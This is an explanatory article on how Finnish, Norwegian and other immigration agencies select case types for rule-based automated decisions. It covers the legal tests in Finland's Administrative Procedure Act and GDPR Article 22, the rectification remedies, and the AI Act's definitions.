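# How immigration agencies choose case types for automated decisions, write the rules and refer cases to officials

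## What an automated immigration decision is

An automated immigration decision is one that a computer system issues on a residence permit, a registration or citizenship without an official reviewing or approving the case. Finland and Norway make such decisions for applicants including students and people seeking citizenship. In both countries, the system can only grant applications, and any it cannot grant go to an official for a decision.

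The Finnish Immigration Service (Migri) and the Norwegian Directorate of Immigration (UDI) use systems that apply rules people wrote in advance. Migri tells applicants in its *Frequently asked questions* that its automated decisions use no artificial intelligence. In contrast, some of the Canadian immigration department's tools also use rules that a computer derived from past data.

### One student's application

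A student from outside the European Union with a place on a degree programme at a Finnish university might apply from home for a first residence permit. The student fills in a form in Enter Finland, the online service of the Finnish Immigration Service (Migri), pays the fee there and attaches the required papers. These include bank statements for the past six months, according to Migri's *Current information about processing of students’ and their family members’ applications* (2026).

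The student then goes in person to a Finnish mission, or to a service point of VFS, the foreign ministry's partner company, to prove their identity and give fingerprints. The estimated processing time starts only on the day of this visit, according to *General information*, the University of Jyväskylä's guidance for incoming students.

The system first collects data from the form and from official registers, so much depends on who filled in the form. On 3 December 2026, the Finnish Immigration Service (Migri) reported in *Maahanmuuttovirasto ehkäisee hyväksikäytön riskiä puuttumalla tehostetusti Enter Finland -verkkopalvelun väärinkäyttöön* that agents quite commonly complete applications in the applicant's place, which it sees as a risk of exploitation. When Migri suspects that someone other than the applicant controlled an account, it can now lock the account and hold the application until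 it has confirmed that the applicant completed it.

Next the system checks conditions. A condition is one legal requirement that the application must meet, and a processing rule sets out how the system checks it. Some checks are simple, such as whether the fee has arrived, while others compare two facts. For example, the Finnish Immigration Service's *Uppehålltillstånd för studerande och forskare* lists criteria in force since 3 June 2026, under which a student may not request a permit that runs longer than the target time for the degree. The system can mark a condition as met if it needs no judgment. Otherwise it sends the condition to an official, so applications follow different processing paths, as the agency's *Automation* explains.

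The system can run register checks, but officials assess the results individually, a step that the Finnish Immigration Service called important for security when it launched the scheme in October 2023. So an official may well have looked at part of a file that ends in an automated decision. The Finnish Immigration Service's *Automated decision* allows for this, since the system decides as soon as the student has paid and proved their identity, and "our system or our specialist" has checked the conditions. But no official reviews the case as a whole or approves its outcome.

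The last two steps are drafting and deciding. When the application meets every condition and fits the published criteria, the system writes and issues the decision. The decision states that it is automated and gives contact details for questions. If an attachment is missing or an answer is unclear, the case goes to an official, which is called a referral. After granting a permit, Migri uses automated register checks to see whether the student still meets the conditions. It began this monitoring on 28 September 2023, three weeks before its first automated decision.

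Norway's citizenship process involves more human work before the automated step. *Evaluering av arbeidet med automatisering av saksbehandling i UDI* (2022), an evaluation by A-2 Norge and Menon Economics for UDI, describes the steps. The applicant appears before the local police or a Norwegian mission, where staff check identity papers and complete a checklist that the system later reads. Most cases then go to the police security service for about three weeks. UDI sent these over only once a month, so an applicant who had just missed a transfer could wait seven weeks before the system applied any rules. UDI still counts such a case as fully automated if none of its own caseworkers had to assess it, regardless of the work done by the police, the mission or the security service.

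### Assistive automation, automated decisions and sorting models

Before 2023 the Finnish system checked conditions and produced draft decisions, but an official had to validate each draft. Migri calls this assistive automation. An automated decision can use the same kinds of checks and drafts without the validation. Removing the validation is a small technical change but a large legal one, and Migri could not make it until Finland had general legislation on automated decisions.

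A sorting model assigns applications to routes or risk tiers, whether or not it goes on to decide them. The Finnish system also routes cases, but it does so by checking whether the file contains a condition that requires an official. A sorting model may instead estimate how complex or risky an application is from features it shares with earlier ones. Anyone can check a written rule against the statute, but reviewing a rule derived from past data also requires examining the old cases, because the rule carries over their patterns, good or bad.

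Assistive automation can also use generative AI. Norway's Immigration Appeals Board is testing Copilot Chat with up to 20 experienced case officers, who use it for tasks such as writing up the background of a case in a draft decision, according to the European Union's asylum agency, EUAA. The officers handle the rest of the case as before.

### Discretion

Discretion is judgment that the law requires someone to exercise on the facts of the individual case. It is the main limit on automation in both countries. UDI says in *When can we decide a case automatically?* that it can automate only where the regulations set clear conditions, and not where it must consider discretionary terms.

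Checking an applicant's age requires no discretion. A rule compares the date of birth with a fixed limit, and two officials doing the same calculation would get the same answer. Computas, the company that built Norway's citizenship system, reports in *Automated case processing for UDI* that one of the system's first rules checked whether an applicant was over or under 18.

The Norwegian language requirement is harder to automate. If the test results UDI receives electronically show a pass, the system can mark the condition as met. If they do not, the applicant may still qualify, for instance because of a health problem, and a caseworker must read the attached documents and judge whether they justify an exception. An agency therefore has to identify which applicants raise a question that calls for judgment under each paragraph of its statute, rather than classify whole paragraphs as automatic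 or manual.

Missing data can look like discretion from the outside, since both send a case to an official. In Finnish citizenship cases, the system cannot mark a condition as met when another authority's register doesn't supply all the information. The official may then only need to establish a fact, without exercising any judgment. Better data would let an agency automate more of these cases, but not those where the law requires judgment. Together, missing data and required judgment leave much of the work with officials. Migri estimated that most successful citizenship applicants would still get a decision confirmed by an official.

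### Why agencies automate

Agencies automate decisions to get through more cases with the staff they have. Migri aims to decide student and employee permits in one month on average, and it expects automation to make decisions more uniform and free specialists for cases that need them. University students, the main group in the first phase, made up only about a quarter of the students coming to Finland each year. The other students were to benefit indirectly from the time officials saved.

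The Finnish Immigration Service (Migri) came under strain because changes in the law increased demand for permanent residence and citizenship at the end of 2025, while staff numbers at its service points had fallen by about a quarter amid budget savings, as it reported in *Asiakaskysynnän kasvu ja henkilöstöresurssien väheneminen vaikuttavat Maahanmuuttoviraston asiakaspalveluun*. The number of international students had grown from 2022, but first applications for student permits fell by 4 per cent in 2025, to 13,565, according to Migri's *Maahanmuuton tilastot 2025* (2026). Across all its work, the agency received 180,521 applications that year and made 177,890 decisions.

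By November 2026 the Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman, who checks that Finnish authorities follow the law, had found that Migri could not meet all its statutory deadlines. UA.News' *Ombudsman finds problems with application processing times at Migri*, citing the Finnish broadcaster Yle, reports that 61 per cent of family-tie permits were decided within the nine-month limit in 2026. There were also queues for citizenship and permanent residence. Automation does little for these applicants directly, so any relief has to come from the hours officials save on other files. Finnish law does not allow automated decisions for family members, and a citizenship application still waits its turn because automation changes only how the decision is made.

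Much of the wait for a decision can be time spent in a queue. In Norway, a citizenship case took a caseworker under two hours on average, yet in earlier years many applicants waited about a year. In 2019 UDI deliberately lengthened the wait by giving citizenship the lowest priority among its residence cases, because it expected the new system to clear the backlog. Norway allowed dual citizenship from 1 January 2020, and applications rose from about 20,000 in 2019 to 49,000 in 2020. A-2 Norge and Menon Economics doubted that UDI could have recruited and trained staff fast enough to process the applications manually.

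Malik and Lepinkäinen (2022) argue in *Between algorithmic and analogue harms* that manual processing and automation can each harm applicants, and that governments need to consider both. They examine Migri, Finland's immigration agency, after 2015, when a large number of asylum applications created a backlog that left many people waiting for years. Automating part of the work might have helped reduce the backlog, but features of the Finnish constitutional system were an obstacle. Applicants were thus probably spared the harms of a system introduced too early, but they also went without any help it might have given them.

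The argument rests on policy and legal documents, so it shows how the state weighed these harms but does not measure them. Finland has since passed the legislation and Migri has automated some decisions, but not those for the asylum seekers with whom the article begins. Someone who has ever applied for international protection cannot get even a student permit through an automated decision.

Officials who decide cases by hand also make mistakes unrelated to delay. After a newspaper reported a mishandled case, Migri's lawyers examined 176 refusals of extended permits from 2022 and found that the agency had failed its legal duties in 16 of them, according to Helsinki Times' *Finnish Immigration Service completes legality control of negative decisions*. In most of these, officials had not investigated enough or had not heard the applicant or the family. A system that only grants permits would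 have left these cases to officials, so it could have prevented the refusals only by giving officials more time.

### From the Norwegian pilot to the Finnish list of 2026

UDI started with a pilot on family immigration with skilled workers, a case type with around 4,000 applications a year. It began work on a system for citizenship cases in 2019 and launched it in 2020. UDI fully automated just over 2,000 of the roughly 21,000 citizenship cases it processed in 2020, and 19,000 of about 45,000 in 2021. By January 2023 an automated process also handled around 90 per cent of first-time cases of collective protection, the group-based permit for people fleeing Ukraine, according to EUAA. UDI's *Årsrapport 2025* reports that the automation team received money in autumn 2025 to extend its system to all family immigration.

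In 2018, Canada's immigration department began using a model to sort online visitor-visa applications from China and India.

The Finnish Immigration Service (Migri) had used assistive automation for several years before it made its first automated decisions on 19 October 2023, five months after the general legislation took effect. It has since added case types. The start dates below come from Migri's *Criteria for automated decisions* and *Other residence permits* and, for researchers, its *Automated decisions possible for researchers who apply for an extended permit* (2025).

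| Case type automated in late 2026 | Since | Who can qualify |
|---|---|---|
| First residence permit for studies | 19 October 2023 | Exchange students and university degree students; since 3 June 2026 also degree students at universities of applied sciences |
| Renewal of residence permit cards and residence cards | 25 April 2024 | Holders of permanent permits; since 15 December 2025 also permanent residents under the Brexit withdrawal agreement |
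| Citizenship | 2 May 2024 | Adults who apply without co-applicants and hold another citizenship |
| EU registration for work or studies | 21 November 2024 | People who have already started the work or studies and apply without family members |
| Extended permit for researchers | 24 March 2025 | Employees of Finnish research organisations with no gap between contracts |

The list omits asylum, family permits and first permits for employees. Some of the omissions are contested. In April 2026 the Social Democratic member of parliament Saku Nikkanen asked the government why people of Finnish descent still have to renew their permits on paper, which costs 430 euros, compared with 230 for an online application. Nikkanen (2026) argues in *Kirjallinen kysymys Maahanmuuttoviraston toiminnallisen tehokkuuden teknisestä parantamisesta* that the central condition, Finnish ancestry, cannot change after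 the first permit, and that officials have already verified it.

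## What the law lets an agency decide without an official

The Finnish list excludes family permits and first permits for employees mainly because of a condition about remedies in the Administrative Procedure Act. The condition comes from European data protection law, which by default bans fully automated decisions.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right covers decisions on residence permits, which have legal effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, decisions made with the person's explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. An immigration agency has no contract with its applicants, and consent means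 little when someone needs the permit to start a job or a degree, so in practice the agency needs a law that authorises automated decisions.

### Why Finland passed a general law first

The Finnish government first tried to write that law for Migri alone. It included rules on automated decisions in 2018 and 2019 bills about personal data in immigration administration, according to the Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle Maahanmuuttoviraston automaattisen päätöksenteon oikaisuvaatimusta koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2022). The Constitutional Law Committee, which checks bills against the constitution, replied in 2019 that the government had to examine general administrative law first. Laws for specific fields could then refine a general law.

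In *Valiokunnan mietintö HaVM 39/2022 vp*, its report on the law that eventually passed, Parliament's Administration Committee (Hallintovaliokunta) summarises the legal concerns about automated decisions. Authorities may use public power only on the basis of law, the public must be able to see how they use it, and officials must be answerable for what they do in office. The general laws did not settle how several of these requirements applied to automated decisions, including who would answer for a mistake when nobody had looked at the case. The GDPR did not fill this gap, because its rules protect personal data and were not written to secure good administration.

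The Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman and the Chancellor of Justice, who also oversees the legality of what authorities do, had found that the Tax Administration and the social insurance institution, Kela, lacked the legal basis they needed for their automated procedures. A law for Migri alone would not have given them one. The Constitutional Law Committee also wanted the law itself to show the grounds on which an authority may select matters for automation, and it held that automation does not suit decisions that call for wide discretion.

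The committee's demand delayed Migri, which issued its first automated permit about four years later. Agencies that were already making automated decisions were less affected, because the new law let them continue for 18 months while they changed their systems to comply.

### The test in chapter 8b

Finland's parliament adopted the law on 23 February 2023. The parliamentary record of the adopted text, *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 303/2022 vp*, contains a new chapter 8b of the Administrative Procedure Act (sections 53e to 53g). An authority must meet the chapter's conditions as well as any requirements in other laws.

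Under Section 53e, an authority may decide a matter automatically if nothing in it requires case-by-case discretion, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. Migri's system may therefore issue a student's permit after an official has assessed the register checks.

The wording of this test changed on its way through parliament. The government's draft let an authority automate matters that, in the authority's own advance consideration, did not require discretion. The Constitutional Law Committee pointed out that legality would then depend on whether the authority had considered the question beforehand, not on how much discretion the matter really involved. An agency that considered the question and reached the wrong answer could still have met the condition. Under the adopted text, the test is whether the matter actually requires discretion. The agency must still consider this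 in advance, but its conclusion no longer determines whether automation is lawful.

The Information Management Act, which parliament amended at the same time, defines processing rules as rules that a natural person has drawn up in advance to steer automatic processing. Hallintovaliokunta notes that this requirement in practice excludes AI systems that learn, although an official may still use one as an aid. It also expects the authority to interpret the statute while writing the rules, and to consider the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child if the matter concerns a child. The Finnish Immigration Service (Migri) accepts EU citizens from the age of 16 for automated registration as students, so some minors qualify, but those who register for work must be 18.

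Section 53f contains the remedy condition. Section 53g requires the decision to state that it was automated and where to find the published deployment decision, which is the authority's formal decision to put the procedure into use. Unlike an ordinary Finnish decision, an automated decision doesn't have to name a person who can give further information.

Applicants receive this kind of notice only once their case has been decided. Hallintovaliokunta thought that people should also be told at the start that a system might decide their case, and how they could get a human to consider it. It left this out of the new law because the GDPR already requires authorities to inform people. It also accepted that an authority often cannot predict at the start whether a case will continue to be handled automatically.

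### How the remedy condition shapes the system

Under section 53f, an authority may issue an automated decision only if the person concerned can demand rectification free of charge. Rectification is a review inside the authority that made the decision, or inside another authority that shares responsibility for the same personal data. The person must be able to request it for every part of the decision, and section 53e forbids automated decisions on these requests, so an official must decide them. This is how Finland provides the human involvement that the GDPR lists among its safeguards.

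The one exception is that the authority needs no rectification procedure if the automated decision grants what the applicant asked for and the request does not concern another party. Applicants who receive everything they asked for have little to complain about, and few appeal. In 2021, Migri's officials confirmed 42,300 decisions from the system's drafts, nearly all of them grants, and applicants appealed against only 17. The exception protects applicants but not the public interest, because nobody who receives a permit by mistake has a reason to ask for a review. The agency has to find such errors itself.

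Migri depends on the exception, because section 53f makes rectification a condition without creating a right to it. Another statute has to do that. When the general law was being drafted, no such statute covered Migri's decisions on permits or citizenship, and an applicant who disagreed had to appeal to an administrative court. A court appeal is a stronger remedy in some respects, but it doesn't satisfy section 53f. The result looks like this for a matter that has already passed the test on discretion:

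| What the decision does | Is there another party? | Can a system issue it? |
|---|---|---|
| Grants the whole request | No | Yes, directly under the general law |
| Grants the whole request | Yes | Only if the applicant has a right to rectification |
| Grants part of the request, or refuses it | Either | Only if the applicant has a right to rectification |

So Migri cannot let the system refuse an applicant, even when a rule could establish without any judgment that the applicant fails a fixed condition. An official must sign the refusal.

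Partial grants are a less obvious problem. An official who thinks a student has asked for too long a permit can grant a shorter one, but the student then gets less than they requested. This is probably why a student who applies for a period well beyond the target time for the degree cannot get an automated decision. The criteria exclude people who apply together with relatives for a similar reason, since a relative with their own application may count as another party.

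For employees, the other party can be the employer, if the law gives employers duties in the permit process and a right of appeal. Family and work permits are Migri's largest groups. The Finnish Government observed in 2022 that these always involve either a co-applicant or an employer with a limited legal standing. It feared that automation would do little to shorten processing times if the agency could not use it for these permits.

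Other Finnish authorities also leave refusals to officials. Kela checks each month which graduates qualify for help with their student loans, and its system either issues a positive decision or proposes a refusal. The National Land Survey (Maanmittauslaitos) tells customers on its page *Automated decision-making* that an officer takes over if the decision would be negative. Agencies may have reasons for this practice besides section 53f, since they have to explain a refusal and people are far more likely to contest one.

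### HE 276/2022, the bill to create a right to rectification

On 5 August 2022, the interior ministry asked for comments on a draft that would have supplied the missing remedy by letting applicants demand free rectification whenever Migri had decided their case automatically. The draft covered five acts, including those on citizenship, students and seasonal workers. It would also have let Migri automate refusals, partial grants and cases with several parties, as long as they required no discretion.

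In *Lausunto OKV/2017/21/2022* (Oikeuskanslerinvirasto, 2022), the Office of the Chancellor of Justice did not object to rectification as such, but found the draft too vague because the proposed sections did not name the case types in which an applicant could use it. Whether the remedy was available depended on whether a system or an official at Migri had decided the case. Other commenters raised concerns about equality, since two people refused on the same ground could have had different remedies, at Migri if a system had refused them and in court if an official had.

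The government therefore tied the right to demand rectification to case types in bill HE 276/2022, which it gave to parliament on 17 November 2022. Every applicant in a listed case type could demand rectification, whether an official or an automated system had made the decision. This answered the objection about equality, but it extended the remedy to hard cases that officials had refused after a full assessment. Migri expected each request to take about as much work as handling the application again from the beginning.

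The government dropped student permits for this reason. Most are granted, but refusals can involve demanding assessments, and the government thought refused applicants should be able to go straight to court. It also dropped seasonal work certificates because it expected hundreds of free requests a year. The bill still covered EU Blue Cards, which are permits for highly qualified employees, and permits for specialists, managers, artists, journalists and some other workers who are rarely refused. It left out professional athletes and coaches, whose applications more often need an official's attention. It also excluded any permit decision that Migri had combined with a removal decision, so that a court could hear both together.

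Migri could have automated grants to specialists without the bill if the law on employers had not changed. Another bill, HE 114/2022, gave employers new duties and with them a right of appeal, which made the employer a party to the case. Finnish policy is normally to avoid rectification in cases with several parties, because one party's request can affect the interests of the others. Oikeuskanslerinvirasto had asked for a fuller account of who the parties were in each kind of case and why their interests would not compete. The Finnish Government replied that the worker and the employer both want the worker to be able to start or continue the job, and this is usually true of a grant.

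Parliament took up the rectification bill on 1 December 2022. The minutes of that sitting, Eduskunta's *Pöytäkirjan asiakohta PTK 133/2022 vp* (2022), record a proposal to send it to the Administration Committee. It is unclear whether the bill became law. Parliament did pass a reform of work permits, and Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 278/2022 vp* lists specialists and Blue Cards under the new section numbers proposed in HE 114/2022. Yet in late 2026 Migri automated neither, and its published criteria contained no automated refusals in any case type. This would be expected if the rectification bill had lapsed, although an agency can also leave a power unused. Anyone planning to extend automation to these permits would have to check the Aliens Act in force for a right to rectification before writing any rules.

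### Norway and Sweden

Norway covers automated immigration decisions in section 17-7 c of its Immigration Regulations, added on 28 February 2020, and automated citizenship decisions in section 13A-3 of its Citizenship Regulations. The Finnish Government compared other countries' rules while preparing its bill, and reports that a Norwegian automated decision may rest on discretionary provisions only if the outcome is beyond dispute.

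Those last words make the Norwegian rule, as written, slightly more permissive. An agency could automate a case under a provision that mentions special reasons, for example, provided that nobody could reasonably disagree about the answer. In Finland, the agency would have to show that the case required no discretion. The two tests may often lead to the same result, since a question with only one possible answer requires little judgment. But under the Norwegian wording, someone must decide in advance when an outcome is indisputable, and an agency under pressure to clear a backlog has an incentive to treat more outcomes as indisputable.

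In Norway, people can have an automated decision reviewed manually, and UDI tells applicants that a person will consider their appeal. The regulation covers UDI's decisions but not the appeals board's, and UDI must regularly check its use of automation by hand. The regulation does not permit a system with its own "intelligent" judgment to handle complex assessments, because of the risk of unintended discrimination. UDI says the rule allows automated rejections as well as grants when the conditions are clear, but it automates only grants.

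Sweden went further still. Section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act, a general statute, allows authorities to make automated decisions, and Sweden saw no need for a separate law on migration. The Swedish Migration Agency's uses in 2022, as the Finnish bill lists them, included several refusals:

- It refused citizenship automatically if the applicant had no permanent residence permit.
- It rejected an application if the fee or signature was still missing after a reminder.
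- It turned down late claims from local bodies for the cost of schooling.

All of these depend on a fact that a system can read from a register or a date, so the refusal requires little judgment. Sweden's example suggests that Finland excludes refusals because of its choice of remedy, not because the GDPR requires it. A missing permit may be an error in the register, and a person refused because of a faulty record needs a quick way to reach an official. For work permits, the agency sorted simple cases by occupation and automated some of the steps, but not all, in occupations with a high rate of grants.

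Few other countries had followed by then. Belgium, Denmark, Lithuania and the Netherlands told the Finnish interior ministry that they made no fully automated immigration decisions.

### Fixed criteria and the duty to keep an open mind

New Zealand and Australia, which are outside the GDPR, have immigration statutes that explicitly permit automated decisions. New Zealand's Immigration Act 2009 provides for systems that apply predetermined criteria in line with immigration instructions, the government's published policy on who should receive a visa. Australia's power is broader. Section 495A of its Migration Act 1958 allows the minister to arrange for a computer program to make decisions and exercise powers under listed parts of migration law, and treats the result as the minister's own decision. If the program malfunctions, section 495B allows the minister to substitute a decision more favourable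 to the applicant.

The Australian section contains no exception for discretion. The Senate's Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Bills, which reviews bills for their effect on individual rights, has objected to powers of this kind because fixed criteria may fetter discretion. In the common-law tradition, an official given discretion by parliament must consider the merits of each case. The official may follow a policy, but must be willing to depart from it if the facts warrant. A program that applies the policy to everyone cannot make such exceptions. A minister who uses one to exercise a discretionary power may have decided every future case when the rules were approved.

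The strength of this objection depends on what happens to people who fail the criteria. If the system refuses them, the objection is hard to answer, because no one has considered whether they deserve an exception. If the system can only grant applications and sends the rest to an official, the official can still depart from the policy. Part of the objection remains even then, because a statute may allow an official to refuse a person who meets every stated criterion, perhaps on character grounds, and an automatic grant removes the chance to consider this. Finland's test avoids the problem by keeping such cases out of automation until an official has assessed the discretionary part.

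Canada's Immigration and Refugee Protection Act lets ministers and officers use automated systems to make decisions. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, an administrative policy that binds federal departments, requires more human involvement when a system's likely effects are greater. Departments score those effects from I to IV in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. At levels I and II the system may decide without an official's direct involvement, but at levels III and IV a human must make the final decision.

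The Canadian directive's scale measures how much harm a mistake could do, while the Finnish test depends on whether the rule leaves room for judgment and on the remedy. A decision can have grave consequences and still involve no discretion, as when a fixed age limit determines whether someone keeps the right to stay. An agency that wants to be able to defend its choice of case types has good reason to consider both harm and the Finnish criteria, even if its own law requires only one of the two tests.

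### When an official's approval does not count

Most of these laws apply only to decisions made without a human, so an agency might try to avoid them by having an official click a button. Oikeuskanslerinvirasto quotes explanatory notes from Finland's draft law, under which the approving official must review the substance and correctness of the decision with due care. If the approval is purely formal, chapter 8b still applies.

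In May 2022 Migri told the ministry preparing the law that, under its own guidance, officials rechecked the conditions the system had verified, or the correctness of the system's draft, only in exceptional cases. The official was responsible for making sure that a person or the system had checked each condition. Migri concluded that, by the draft law's criteria, it was already making automated decisions as well as using assistive automation. Before 2023, the official validation that separated the two therefore sometimes involved little rechecking.

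The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a related result in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise the person would have had no effective protection, because SCHUFA could attribute the decision to the bank, which could attribute it to an employee.

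If a sorting model marks visa applications as high risk and officials go on to refuse nearly all of them, then on the court's reasoning the risk mark may be the real decision and would need its own legal basis and safeguards. However, a migration agency that both scores and decides cannot send the applicant from one organisation to another, so the gap that troubled the court is smaller. A model that only determines which official opens the file first also has less effect on the outcome. An agency should therefore collect evidence on how often officials depart from the score and whether they have the time and information to do so.

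If the ruling does apply, it is hard to reconcile with the Finnish assurance that officials may use learning AI as an aid. If officials rely on a model trained on old cases so heavily that its output counts as the decision, the agency could no longer defend the model as an aid. It also could not easily bring the model under chapter 8b, which requires rules that people wrote in advance, because the model has no such rules.

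Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR, which generally banned significant decisions made solely by automated means, with Articles 22A to 22D, which generally permit them. The limits are tighter where a decision uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Agencies must give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. What officials do still matters, because a decision counts as solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement. Whoever assesses this must consider how far profiling produced the outcome. A caseworker signing whatever the system proposes would probably not count as meaningful involvement.

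### Whether rules written by people count as AI

The EU's AI Act sets its own threshold by defining an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12 in the preamble adds that the definition should not cover systems based on rules defined only by people to execute operations automatically.

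Migri's processing rules fit that description closely, because Finnish law requires a natural person to draw them up in advance. Comparing a bank balance with a fixed sum involves no inference. On this reading, Migri is right to tell applicants that its automated decisions use no AI, and its system falls outside the Act. If a European agency used a tool with rules derived from past decisions, as some Canadian tools have, the Act would cover it, even if the finished rules fit on one page.

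Mixed systems are harder to classify. The same recital counts some logic- and knowledge-based techniques as AI when they infer conclusions from encoded knowledge, so software that runs on rules written by people may still count as AI if it draws inferences from them in ways nobody specified. A rule written by people may also act on the output of a machine-learning model, such as one that reads bank statements or estimates whether a document is forged. The agency then has to assess that model separately under the AI Act.

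The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, and systems that assess the risk a traveller or migrant poses. It does not include citizenship applications. The duties for high-risk systems, which include risk management, documentation and human oversight, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for migration systems.

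Article 22 of the GDPR covers any decision with legal effects that rests solely on automated processing, whether the decision comes from a neural network or from a rule written by an official. A system can therefore fall outside the AI Act and still have to meet every requirement in chapter 8b.

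## Choosing the case types to automate

A case type that passes every legal test may still be a poor choice for automation if few people apply or if most files contain something that a rule cannot settle. Before writing any rules, an agency therefore makes a case-type assessment, in which it judges which case types, and which cases within them, a system can decide without discretion.

The Finnish Immigration Service looks for what it calls standard cases, which are applications that it judges it must always decide in the same way. Even if officials grant 98 out of 100 applications in a group, the group is not standard until the agency has a rule that identifies the other two in advance.

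The definition applies to applications, so an agency can automate part of a case type. EU citizens can register their right to stay in Finland on several grounds, but Migri automates only work and studies because the others need more case-by-case discretion. More than half of applicants use these two grounds, so the agency could leave out the others and still cover most applications.

### The assessment step by step

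The Finnish bill on rectification and the Norwegian evaluation of UDI's citizenship system contain most of what an assessment needs. Put together, they suggest this procedure:

1. Forecast how many applications will arrive in the years when the system will run, and how much of an official's time each automated decision would save.
2. Find the share of applications that officials grant. A system that can only grant will never automate more than this share.
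3. Find how many decisions applicants appeal against. Frequent appeals suggest that the law leaves room for disagreement.
4. List the conditions and estimate, for each one, how many applications raise a question that needs judgment.
5. For the remaining questions, find the register or form field that holds the answer, and check that the agency has a legal right to read it.
6. Find out whether a co-applicant, an employer or anyone else counts as a party.

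A Finnish agency would do well to start with the last step, because it requires little more than the statute and the answer can end the assessment at once. Steps 4 and 5 take the most work. According to A-2 Norge and Menon Economics, UDI started two systems, for citizenship and for people fleeing Ukraine, without adequately analysing what data it needed and where the data would come from.

### Seven Finnish case types in 2021

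In its 2022 bill, the Finnish Government gave figures for seven case types in which Migri used assistive automation and expected to be able to automate some decisions. The last two columns show what share of all decisions officials made from a draft the system produced.

| Case type | Decisions in 2021 | Granted in 2021 | Assistive automation in 2020 | Assistive automation in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
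| First permit for studies | 6,323 | 92.3% | 55% | 70% |
| Extended permit for studies | 3,156 | 93.3% | 32% | 49% |
| First permit for research | 984 | 98.0% | not yet in use | 26% |
| Extended permit for research | 1,836 | 98.7% | 55% | 78% |
| Citizenship | 7,037 | 86.3% | 56% | 78% |
| First permit for specialists | 1,370 | 94.4% | not yet in use | 30% |
| Extended permit for specialists | 1,800 | 98.1% | 40% | 76% |

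Citizenship and first student permits had the highest volumes, together making up 59 per cent of the decisions in the table. Because the system drafted only grants, the grant rate for each case type set the largest share of decisions that it could draft, but was a poor guide to how close it would get to that limit. Citizenship had the lowest grant rate, yet the system drafted 78 per cent of all citizenship decisions, or about nine in ten of the grants. For first research permits, officials granted 98 per cent of applications, but the system drafted only 26 per cent of the decisions.

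Some of the shares are probably low because Migri started automating those case types later. In 2020, it had not yet introduced assistive automation for first permits for research or specialists. In the five case types that already had it, the share rose by 15 to 36 percentage points in a year.

A case type's grant rate can also make it look more contested than it is. In 2021 Migri granted 1,293 first permits to specialists and refused 21. Another 56 decisions were neither grants nor refusals, presumably because applicants had withdrawn or their cases had lapsed. So 5.6 per cent of the decisions were not grants, but only 1.5 per cent were refusals.

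Applicants for these permits lodged five appeals that year from 1,370 decisions, or about one appeal for every four refusals. The ratio of appeals to decisions helps an agency predict its workload, but the ratio of appeals to refusals better shows how often people dispute a refusal. Across all the work permits that the bill would have opened to rectification, appeals fell from 1.9 per cent of decisions in 2020 to 1.0 per cent in 2021. In 24 of the 62 cases in 2021, the applicant was also appealing against a removal decision.

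An official may have assessed one of the conditions before the system produced its draft, so the assistive column does not show how many decisions the system could make alone. For citizenship, the system had drafted nine in ten grants, but Migri estimated that it would issue fewer than half of grants without an official.

The column may still be a good guide to which case types to try first. By late 2026 Migri had automated decisions in three of the seven case types: first permits for studies, extended permits for research, and citizenship. These had the highest assistive shares among the five case types in which no employer counted as a party. Ranking those five by grant rate would have put first research permits well ahead of citizenship. Seven case types are too few to prove much, but the result makes sense, since a draft shows that the system found the data and that someone resolved any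 question of judgment. Extended permits for specialists did about as well as those for researchers on every figure in the table, but officials kept deciding them because the employer has a right of appeal.

### Why athletes and asylum seekers stayed with officials

The bill left professional athletes, coaches and referees out of the new right to rectification, and so out of automation. Their applications led to more refusals and appeals than other permits in the same section of the Aliens Act, and many of those refused would probably have requested rectification, since it was free. A system may well have been able to grant some athletes' applications, but the whole group was excluded because of the expected cost of reviewing the difficult cases.

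The government took its criteria from the preparatory works to an earlier reform of administrative law. Under them, rectification suits matters that an authority decides routinely and in large numbers, particularly if they are legally simple or the courts have settled how to interpret the rules. It does not suit matters that usually call for demanding legal judgment, or in which the person needs to reach a court quickly. The criteria concern a remedy, but they also describe fairly well the case types worth assessing for automation.

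Asylum fails on nearly all of them. The Finnish interior ministry said in August 2022, in a statement republished by IEU Monitoring (2022), that asylum applications involve a range of issues that need individual examination and "overall consideration", so officials would continue to process them. The need for overall consideration is probably the harder obstacle to automation. A system might be able to confirm some facts in an asylum case, such as the applicant's nationality, but an official still has to weigh the facts together to reach a decision.

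### The staged start with students

The Finnish Immigration Service (Migri) began with applications from degree students at universities and exchange students at all institutions because these rarely need individual assessment. It described the October 2023 launch as a limited pilot to make sure the system worked as intended, and said it would add other groups depending on the results.

The next large group, degree students at the more vocational universities of applied sciences, waited more than two and a half years, until the deployment decision of 3 June 2026. The Finnish Immigration Service still limits the scheme to people who apply from abroad. Students in an EU mobility programme such as Erasmus+ do not qualify, and several other exclusions depend on the applicant's circumstances.

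Student numbers rose in the meantime but had begun to fall by 2025. Migri decided 6,323 first applications from students in 2021 and received 13,565 in 2025. The agency's foresight network, a group of experts, meets three times a year to forecast applications. In June 2026 it expected student numbers to fall further and industrial projects to increase work-based applications, according to the Finnish Immigration Service's *Assessing the future of immigration* (2026). If the forecast holds, the new rules will apply to a shrinking group, while demand will grow for work permits, which Migri mostly cannot automate. An agency that estimates volumes from past years will miss changes like these.

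### Norway's target of 70 per cent

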